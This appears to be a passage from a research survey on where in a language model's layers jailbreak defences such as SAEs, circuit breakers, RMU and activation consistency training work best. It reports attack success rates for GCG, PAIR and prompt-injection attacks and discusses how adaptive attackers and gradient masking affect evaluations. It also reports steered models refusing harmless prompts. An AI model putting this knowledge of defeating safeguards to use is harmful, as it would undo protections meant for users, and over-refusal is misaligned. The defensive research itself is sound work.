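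The edit preserved utility but gave little protection. On Just-Eval, in which a judge model rates replies from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, Mistral's average went from 4.54 to 4.53 and Llama's from 4.44 to 4.51. But in Mistral, the ASR rose from 41% to 59% for GCG and from 63% to 75% for PAIR. The average harmfulness of the replies to both attacks still fell by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, which could happen if the edited model refused less often but gave vaguer answers. In Llama, GCG and PAIR became slightly less successful, but the ASR of DeepInception rose from 62% to 70%.

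LED at layer 26 also protected Mistral poorly, so two editing methods have given weak results in its late layers. But Ouyang and colleagues compared only late layers, so their method might have done no better in earlier ones.

### Middle layers chosen in advance

In Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SafeInt*, the model's weights stay fixed, and training shapes a small module that changes the vector of the prompt's last token at one layer:

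h̃ = h + Uᵀ(Wh + b − Uh)

The rows of U are a few perpendicular unit vectors, so Uh gives the position of the vector h along each of them. The module replaces those positions with Wh + b and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Because the replacement depends on h, the module can change the vector a lot for a jailbreak and very little for a harmless request.

Wu and colleagues trained the module on jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and harmless requests. They ran a classifier at layers after the module to separate the three groups. The first training term rewarded changes that made jailbreaks look to the classifier like plain harmful requests, which the model already refuses. The second pulled the jailbreak vectors directly towards those of plain harmful requests. The third, the reconstruction term, penalised any change to the vectors of harmless and plain harmful requests.

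The module sits at layer 12 of two 32-layer models, a relative depth of 0.39. Wu and colleagues chose that layer because their classifiers separated the three groups well from about layer 10 onwards and recognised unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak best in the intermediate layers. They did not search for the best layer. Classifiers of this kind are a poor guide to where an intervention works, but the defence did well. On 50 requests to Vicuna-7B, the ASR of GCG fell from 90% to 0%, and that of TAP, the most successful remaining attack, fell from 84% to 8%. The MT-Bench score fell from 5.21 to 5.09. On Llama-2-7B, no attack succeeded according to the judge model, and the MT-Bench score stayed at about 5.8.

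The researchers then moved the module between layers 10 and 20. Layer 13 gave the lowest ASR, and the intermediate layers generally did better than the later ones. These layers span relative depths of only 0.32 to 0.65, so the researchers tested neither early layers nor very late ones. They measured ASR with a rule based on refusal phrases and did not measure utility in this comparison.

The design also puts later module positions at a disadvantage, because training can align the vectors only at layers after the module. With the module at layer 12, Wu and colleagues aligned 17 layers of Vicuna (15 to 31). With the module at layer 20, at most 11 remain. In a separate test, starting the alignment later weakened the defence, though not drastically. Some of the advantage of layer 13 may therefore come from having more layers to align.

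Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, change the weights instead. On harmful text, training turns the new vector h′ away from the original h by adding a penalty of

max(0, cos(h′, h))

The penalty reaches zero once the two vectors are at right angles. On harmless text, a second penalty keeps h′ close to h. The aim is to interrupt the processing behind a harmful answer, however the attacker phrased the request. This often garbles the output.

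To train circuit breakers in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, Zou and colleagues measured the penalties at layers 10 and 20 (relative depths of 0.32 and 0.65) and trained small added matrices in layers 0 to 20. The mean attack success rate over a range of attacks fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama, while MT-Bench scores fell by less than 1%. In the 2026 comparison by Assogba and colleagues, instruction following in Qwen2.5-7B also fell only slightly with circuit breakers. These are good results for a defence spanning the first two thirds of the model, but they come from one choice of layers, so they can't be used to compare depths.

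### Searches that led to earlier layers

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, argue that low and middle layers matter most. They compared the vectors of about 32,500 prompts in Vicuna-7B and found that plain harmful requests occupy a fairly compact region at each layer. Jailbreaks fell outside that region and were displaced most in the low and middle layers.

Gao and colleagues also moved the vectors of harmful requests in random directions, increasing the distance until the model stopped refusing. At layer 0, refusals fell sharply between distances of 10 and 20, and deeper layers needed larger shifts. They conclude that early layers have a smaller safety boundary. But they did not correct for the length of the residual stream vectors, which are usually longer in late layers, so the same distance is a smaller relative change there.

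Their defence pulls unusual values back towards the average. For an entry x with mean μ at that layer, the new value is

x′ = μ + α tanh(β(x − μ))

The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so x′ is never more than α from the mean. Near the mean, the formula is approximately μ + αβ(x − μ), which leaves ordinary values unchanged only if αβ is about 1.

An automated search chose the layers and settings by maximising

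w × (share of attacks refused) + (1 − w) × (share of layers left alone)

with w set to 0.8. In a 32-layer model, adding a layer therefore pays off if it raises the refusal rate by at least 0.8 percentage points. The formula has no term for utility. It treats every layer as equally costly to change, so it can't find a layer that offers the best balance between robustness and ordinary performance.

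The layers selected by Gao and colleagues' search included 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B, and 2 and 12 in Llama-2-7B. The search began with layers 2 and 12 already switched on, so these results are weaker evidence for low and middle layers than they appear. The layers named for Llama are exactly the starting ones. In the 40-layer Vicuna-13B, the search selected nine layers. Gao and colleagues count six of them as early or intermediate, including layers 26 and 29, which are at relative depths of 0.67 and 0.74. Starting the search from late layers, or from several random choices, would be a better test.

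The protection also varied widely between attacks. The researchers tuned the defence on GCG suffixes, and Vicuna-7B then refused every GCG attack, up from 4%. It refused 76% of PAIR attacks, 58% of DeepInception attacks and 44% of AutoDAN attacks. Utility did not fall, with a Just-Eval average of 3.33 compared with 3.28 for the undefended model.

#### An early advantage that depended on dose

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) aims instead to remove dangerous knowledge, so that a jailbreak has nothing to extract. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics. On text about those topics, training pushes the vector at one layer towards c u, where u is a random direction of length 1 and c is fixed. On other text, it keeps the vector close to its original value. In Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers, they applied both objectives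 to the vector at layer 7 and changed the weights of layers 5 to 7. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

A follow-up, *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), found that RMU with a fixed c works less well in middle and later layers, but that a version that sets c in proportion to the length of the original vector works at most layers. The fixed c probably made the push too weak where the original vectors were long. RMU's advantage in early layers therefore seems to come largely from the strength of the push relative to vector length, which makes the missing correction in the work by Gao and colleagues more important.

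### Defending several depths at once

A designer doesn't have to pick a single layer. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal vectors during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. If g is the part of the model after the disturbed layer, with weights θ, and y is the desired reply, training solves

min over θ of the max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h + δ; θ), y)

The inner step searches for the disturbance δ, of length at most ε, that most increases the loss L. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In 2024, Casper and colleagues applied the idea to image classifiers and language models. They found that, compared with training on attacked inputs, it usually improved both robustness to unfamiliar attacks and performance on clean inputs.

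Sheshadri and colleagues extended it the same year by choosing disturbances that push the model towards a specific harmful behaviour. For jailbreaks, they disturbed the token vectors at the input and the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of 32-layer models. Combining depths avoids relying on one layer, but the results can't show which depths helped.

An older experiment did compare one layer with all of them. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, added random noise to the internal vectors of BERT and RoBERTa, two small models that they used to classify news articles and film reviews. Their defence needs no training. It targets attackers who replace words with synonyms and query the model many times to find out which words matter. The attacker scores a word by how much the model's confidence in the correct label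 drops when that word is removed or masked:

I = f(x) − f(x̃)

Here x is the original text and x̃ is the text without the word. Hoang and colleagues showed that small noise does not change this score's average but makes each measurement vary, so the attacker often picks the wrong words. The variation grows with the amount of noise and with how strongly the output responds to changes at the noisy layer.

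Adding noise at every layer raised RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews under the TextFooler attack from 11.4% to 63.7%, while its clean accuracy fell only from 93.2% to 92.7%. On news articles, accuracy under attack rose less, from 41.0% to 53.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.2%. The designer increases the noise until clean accuracy has fallen by a chosen amount, here at most 1%.

Hoang and colleagues then added noise to only the first, middle or last layer and tested on the news articles. Noise in the first layer protected better than noise in the middle or last, and noise in every layer protected significantly better than noise in any single one. They do not report clean accuracy for each position. If they used the same noise scale throughout, adding noise to every layer disturbed the model much more in total than adding it to one. The first layer may also have done better because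 later layers amplified the noise, which would disturb ordinary predictions as well.

LED gives somewhat better evidence for spreading a defence across layers, because the combination of early and middle layers did better than layer 4 alone on both robustness and utility. But the choice of added layers matters, since replacing the three middle layers with three late ones more than doubled the ASR and lowered the MT-Bench score. Changing more weights within a layer can also weaken the defence. Ouyang and colleagues got the highest ASR when they trained all the weights of their late layers, and lower ones when they trained only some of the attention weights and the normalisation.

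### Why training can change the best layer

A defence inserted into a fixed model changes the input of layers that were never trained to receive it. Let d be the change at the insertion layer, g the later part of the model, and θ₀ its original weights. The loss on ordinary text is then L(g(h + d; θ₀)). If the designer also trains the later weights on ordinary text, it becomes

min over θ of L(g(h + d; θ)) ≤ L(g(h + d; θ₀))

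Training can leave the original weights unchanged, so the best available weights can't do worse than the originals on the training text. How much better they do depends on what the later layers can relearn. An early defence leaves more layers to adapt, so training might reduce its side effects most, which would weaken the main objection to early layers.

This repair can't recover information that the defence has removed completely. Training the later layers only on ordinary text could also teach them to cancel the defence, because such training doesn't penalise losing it. If a designer adds a fixed refusal vector at layer 5 and then trains the later layers on harmless conversations, the easiest way to restore good answers may be to subtract the vector at layer 6. The training therefore has to include attacks, as latent adversarial training does.

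SafeInt instead keeps the later weights fixed and trains a single-layer change that works well with them. Without the reconstruction term in training, Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell to 4.09, a full point below its score with the complete method, and protection was slightly worse. In the LED experiment, moving a single-layer edit between layers 4, 13 and 26 changed MT-Bench by at most 0.19 points. The models and methods differ, but for a learned defence, the training objective may affect ordinary performance more than the choice of layer does.

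Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, build the protection of harmless requests into the mathematics. Instead of adding the same refusal vector r to every prompt, they add a vector that depends on the prompt:

h′ = h + λ Δ h

λ sets the strength, and Δ is a matrix that they calculate from examples. They require Δh to be close to zero for harmless prompts, and then choose Δ so that Δh is as close as possible to r for harmful ones. To meet the first condition, they find the directions that the vectors of harmless prompts don't use and let Δ respond only to those. Harmless prompts then pass almost unchanged, provided they resemble the examples.

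Such a defence can work only at layers where harmful prompts have a sizeable component in directions that harmless prompts hardly use. A designer could therefore choose a layer more precisely by measuring that component at each one before building anything. It might be largest in the middle layers, but the method does not require this.

To test whether training changes the best layer, researchers could insert SAEs at an early, a middle and a late layer of the same model and measure robustness and utility. They would then train the layers after each SAE for the same number of steps, on a mix of ordinary conversations and refused attacks, and measure again. If the early version recovered its utility and still blocked attacks, the argument for choosing a middle layer would apply only to defences added to a model without further training.

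The table lists the layers for each method and how the researchers chose them. The depths for LED and RMU refer to the layers whose weights changed, while those for circuit breakers refer to the layers where the vectors were measured during training.

| Method | Relative depth | Depth tested or assumed | Utility measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LED, in Mistral-7B | 0.06 to 0.19 and 0.42 to 0.48 | Tested at early, middle and late layers | MT-Bench, Just-Eval |
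| Late-layer unlearning by Ouyang and colleagues | 0.94 to 1.00 | Tested among late layers only | Just-Eval, MMLU |
| SafeInt | 0.39 | Assumed, then tested from 0.32 to 0.65 without utility | MT-Bench, Just-Eval |
| Circuit breakers | 0.32 and 0.65 | Assumed | MT-Bench and other benchmarks |
| Activation boundary defence by Gao and colleagues, in Vicuna-7B | 0.16 and 0.39 | Searched, starting from layers 2 and 12 | Just-Eval |
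| RMU, in Zephyr-7B | 0.16 to 0.23 | Tested in a follow-up, where the result depended on dose | MMLU, MT-Bench |
| Latent adversarial training by Sheshadri and colleagues | Input, 0.26, 0.52, 0.77 and 0.97 | Several depths combined | MMLU and other benchmarks |
| Random noise in text classifiers | All layers | Tested at first, middle, last and all layers | Clean accuracy, but not by depth |

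## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Saiyed and colleagues compared SAEs at different depths, but they tested the defended models only with transferred attacks. A different layer may be best against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

### Why a new attack may succeed where an old one fails

Even if an SAE stops every suffix tuned to the undefended model, another suffix might produce vectors that the SAE rebuilds into a state that leads to a harmful answer. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes the same problem in image classifiers, where a defended model can look robust only because it was tested with attacks made for the original model, which has different weaknesses.

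Let L(s; l) be the attacker's loss for suffix s when the SAE is at layer l, with a lower loss meaning that a harmful answer is more likely. If s₀ is the best suffix for the undefended model, a transferred attack reaches L(s₀; l). A perfect adaptive attack reaches

min over s of L(s; l) ≤ L(s₀; l)

The inequality holds because the attacker can always reuse s₀. But the gap between the two sides may differ from layer to layer. An SAE at an early layer might break nearly every old suffix but still leave many new ones that work, while one at a middle layer might break fewer old suffixes but leave few new ones that work.

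Transferred attacks are therefore better evidence of where a defence fails than of where it succeeds. About half of them got past the SAE at Gemma's layer 35, and a competent adaptive attacker should do at least as well there. At layer 5, 0.9% got past, which is a lower limit on such an attacker's success rate.

### Adaptive results at one layer per model

Saiyed and colleagues ran adaptive GCG attacks at only one layer per model. The table compares them with the other tests. The "undefended" column gives the attack success rate (ASR) of suffixes prepared and tried on the undefended model, and the last three columns are for the model with an SAE. The Qwen SAE comes from the public suite used in the depth comparison.

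| Model | SAE layer | Undefended | No suffix | Transferred | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19 | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 34 | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 19 | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 50 | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
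| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 58.8% | – | 32.4% | 38.2% |

In Gemma-2-9B, adaptive suffixes succeeded four times as often as transferred ones. The SAE still halved the attack success rate for adaptive suffixes, compared with an 88% reduction for transferred ones. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, adaptive suffixes succeeded less often than transferred ones, at 14.2% and 22.5% respectively.

The low LLaMA figure overstates the protection, because the same model gave harmful answers to 26.1% of requests with no suffix, and a sensible attacker would leave the suffix out. Measured by the highest of the last three columns for each model, the SAE reduced the ASR by between 35% (Qwen) and 70% (Mistral). An attacker who tried all three options on every request would probably succeed even more often.

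For the six models in the main experiment, Saiyed and colleagues report a median GCG success rate of 55.0% without the defence and 19.05% for adaptive attacks on the defended models. The medians calculated from their table differ slightly, at 53.2% and 20.0%, but not enough to matter here.

These results can't be used to correct the depth comparison. The adaptive ASR ranges from 29 points above the transferred ASR in Gemma-2-9B to 13 points below it in LLaMA-3.3-70B. The difference could vary as much between the layers of one model, which could change their ranking.

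### Signs of a stalled search

The researchers also recorded GCG's gradients during 218 pairs of runs on LLaMA-3.1-8B, with and without the SAE. Adding the SAE raised the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps from 0.50 to 0.80, so GCG kept getting much the same candidate changes from the gradient. The final loss was 31% higher with the SAE (1.08 instead of 0.82). If this loss is the usual average over the tokens of the target answer, the model typically gave each of those tokens a probability of about 34% instead of 44%.

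Saiyed and colleagues conclude that the SAE confines the gradient to fewer directions, which makes the search stall. The evidence for fewer directions comes mainly from LLaMA, where the effective rank (roughly, the number of independent directions in the gradient) fell from 1.88 to 1.72. In Gemma-2-9B the effective rank hardly changed, yet the loss rose by 62%, from 0.38 to 0.61, so something else must account for most of the difficulty in that model.

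An SAE usually makes a model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so part of the higher loss may come from a drop in the probability of any particular answer, harmful or harmless. Measuring the rise in loss on harmless answers would show how much of the increase is specific to the attack.

A stalled search may also just need more time. Saiyed and colleagues tested this by running GCG for 1,500 steps instead of 500 on 50 requests.

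| Suffixes prepared on | Tried on | Model | 500 steps | 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | Defended model | Gemma-2-9B | 10% | 4% |
| Undefended model | Defended model | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 34% | 34% |
| Defended model | Undefended model | Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 38% |
| Defended model | Undefended model | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 24% | 64% |

They conclude from the first two rows that a longer search does not easily get past the SAE. But the 1,000 extra steps tuned those suffixes against the undefended model, which gives no reason to expect them to work better against the defended one.

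The last row is more worrying for the defence. With the longer search, suffixes prepared on the defended LLaMA succeeded on 32 of 50 requests on the undefended model, up from 12, so the search was evidently still improving its suffixes after 500 steps. The adaptive ASR of 14.2% comes from 500-step runs, and an attacker who searches for longer might do considerably better. But all four rows measure transfer, so none shows how the longer search performs against the defended model itself.

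### Gradient masking

A search can also stall because the network's gradients are not useful for finding attacks, which is how *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines gradient masking. The attacks still exist, but a search that follows the gradient misses them. The problem was common in early work on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that were said to withstand white-box attacks and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking.

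Saiyed and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain their results, because the defence still works when the attacker has full access to gradients through the SAE. This rules out the crudest kind of masking, in which the attacker gets no gradient, but a gradient the attacker can access may still be misleading. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* describes networks that learn to make the gradient point the wrong way near a given input without changing anything farther from it.

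An SAE could mislead the search in a specific way. For an SAE that keeps its strongest features at full strength and sets the rest to zero, the effect of a small change in h on the rebuilt vector ĥ is

∂ĥ/∂h = sum over active features i of dᵢ wᵢᵀ

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction and wᵢ is its row of encoder weights. Inactive features contribute nothing to the sum, so if 68 of about 16,000 features are active, the gradient through the SAE contains no information about the other 99.6%, including features that a different suffix would activate. Replacing a whole token can change the vector enough to activate many of them, so the gradient may predict the effect of the replacement poorly. GCG is partly protected from this because it tests replacements on the model before choosing one, but it uses the gradient to select which replacements to test.

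*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists four signs of gradient masking, including black-box attacks doing better than white-box ones. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) applies the same check to attacks transferred from another model. Both LLaMA models show this sign, since transferred suffixes beat adaptive ones by 8 points on the smaller model and 13 on the larger. The three Gemma models, Mistral and Qwen do not show it.

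Another possible explanation for the LLaMA results is that the adaptive suffixes distracted the model from the request, since they did worse than no suffix in both models. BEAST suffixes lowered the overall ASR even on undefended models, which had no SAE to mask anything.

There is also good evidence that masking does not fully explain the robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends testing with transferred attacks because they are particularly good at getting around masked gradients. If an SAE only hid the model's weaknesses, suffixes from the undefended model should still work, but in Gemma-2-9B most of them failed. The SAE must have changed which suffixes succeed. It may also have made the newly successful suffixes harder to find, but the study does not separate these two effects.

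### Activation consistency training

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that many published defences weakened sharply against attacks designed specifically to defeat them. CC-Delta, the steering defence in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, also left models much less safe against PAIR, an attack that revises its prompts in response to the target's replies.

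A defence called activation consistency training (ACT) has done better in its first adaptive tests. Irpan, Turner and colleagues introduced it in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (May 2026), Shah, Brinkmann and Angell applied it to five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

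ACT uses pairs of prompts, each consisting of a plain harmful request and a jailbreak version of it. Training makes the model's internal vectors on the jailbreak match the original model's vectors on the plain request, which the original model would usually refuse. The loss is

sum over layers l and tokens t of ‖h(jailbreak; l, t) − h₀(plain; l, t)‖²

where h comes from the model in training and h₀ from the original. The tokens are the last few before the reply, usually about six, which are the same in both prompts. A similar term on harmless prompts keeps their vectors close to the original ones. For each model, Shah and colleagues used about 100 pairs and 100 harmless prompts.

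They then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model and counted a request as broken if any of 40 attempts succeeded. For comparison, they trained the same models with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which teaches the model to produce the right output instead of the right internal vectors.

| Model | ASR, undefended | ASR with ACT | ASR with BCT | MMLU, undefended | MMLU with ACT |
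|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% | 60.9% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 30% | 80.3% | 75.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 15% | 75.9% | 70.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 57% | 69.6% | 66.9% |

These are strong results, since the attacker succeeded on at least 88% of requests against every undefended model. But ACT lowered MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points, while BCT lowered them by at most 2.4. If the largest acceptable drop in MMLU were 3 points, ACT would qualify only on Gemma-4-E4B, where it gave the least protection.

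It is less clear how often the ACT models refuse harmless requests, because Shah and colleagues measured false refusals only when they steered the undefended models. To do this, they averaged the difference between the ACT model's vectors and the original model's, then added this direction in the original model's later layers. At a moderate strength, the steered Qwen3-8B refused 61% of jailbreaks and none of the harmless prompts. At twice that strength, it refused every jailbreak but also 21% of the harmless prompts. In Qwen3-1.7B, a setting that blocked 99% of jailbreaks also caused the model to refuse 56% of harmless prompts. The ACT models might refuse fewer, because their training includes harmless prompts, but that needs a direct test.

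Adding a steering vector in the later layers of Qwen3-8B restored refusal on jailbreaks that had worked, so those layers were not too late for steering.

ACT was much weaker against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model has to process. On one benchmark, fixed injections succeeded against the defended Qwen3-8B 0.7% of the time, but an adaptive attacker with eight attempts per example succeeded on 59.3%. The repeated attempts account for some of the increase, but the low success rate of fixed attacks was still a poor guide to the defence's strength.

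The type of attack changed which defence looked better. In GPT-OSS-20B, fixed injections on that benchmark succeeded 39.3% of the time against ACT and 27.6% against BCT. Against the adaptive attacker, the rates were 37.0% for ACT and 57.4% for BCT. Changing the type of attack could also reverse a comparison of layers.

ACT provides no evidence about which layer is best, because its loss covers every layer. Shah and colleagues suggest finding the layers that matter and training only on those, which might preserve more utility. They also did not test gradient-based white-box attacks, so the attack success rates they report are not comparable with the GCG results in the SAE study.

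### An adaptive comparison of layers

To measure reverse transfer, Saiyed and colleagues prepared suffixes on versions of Gemma-2-9B defended at five depths and of LLaMA-3.1-8B defended at seven. A useful first step would be to try each set on the defended model it was made for, which would give an adaptive ASR for all 12 versions. At 218 requests per version, this would require generating and judging only about 2,600 replies, with no new search for suffixes.

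A full comparison would also have to control for utility and for the attacker's effort. Researchers would measure utility at every layer and setting, then compare the lowest ASR each layer achieves under the same limit on lost utility. They would count an attack as successful if the request worked with no suffix, a transferred suffix or an adaptive one. Otherwise, a failed adaptive search could make a layer look safe, as may have happened with LLaMA.

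Equal effort is harder to define. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) recommends that evaluations include the budget an attacker needs to break a defence they know about. Running 500 steps at every layer would keep the amount of computation the same, but the search might progress more slowly at some layers. Reporting the attack success rate after 500, 1,500 and 5,000 steps would show whether defending a given layer stops attacks or only delays them.

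The attacks should include at least one that doesn't use gradients, such as a trained attacker model, in case an SAE masks gradients more at some layers than at others. The researchers would also need to tune the attacks separately for each layer, because an attack tuned only on a middle-layer SAE could make the early layers look stronger than they are. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that typical adaptive evaluations are incomplete and that no single strategy would have worked against every defence it studied.
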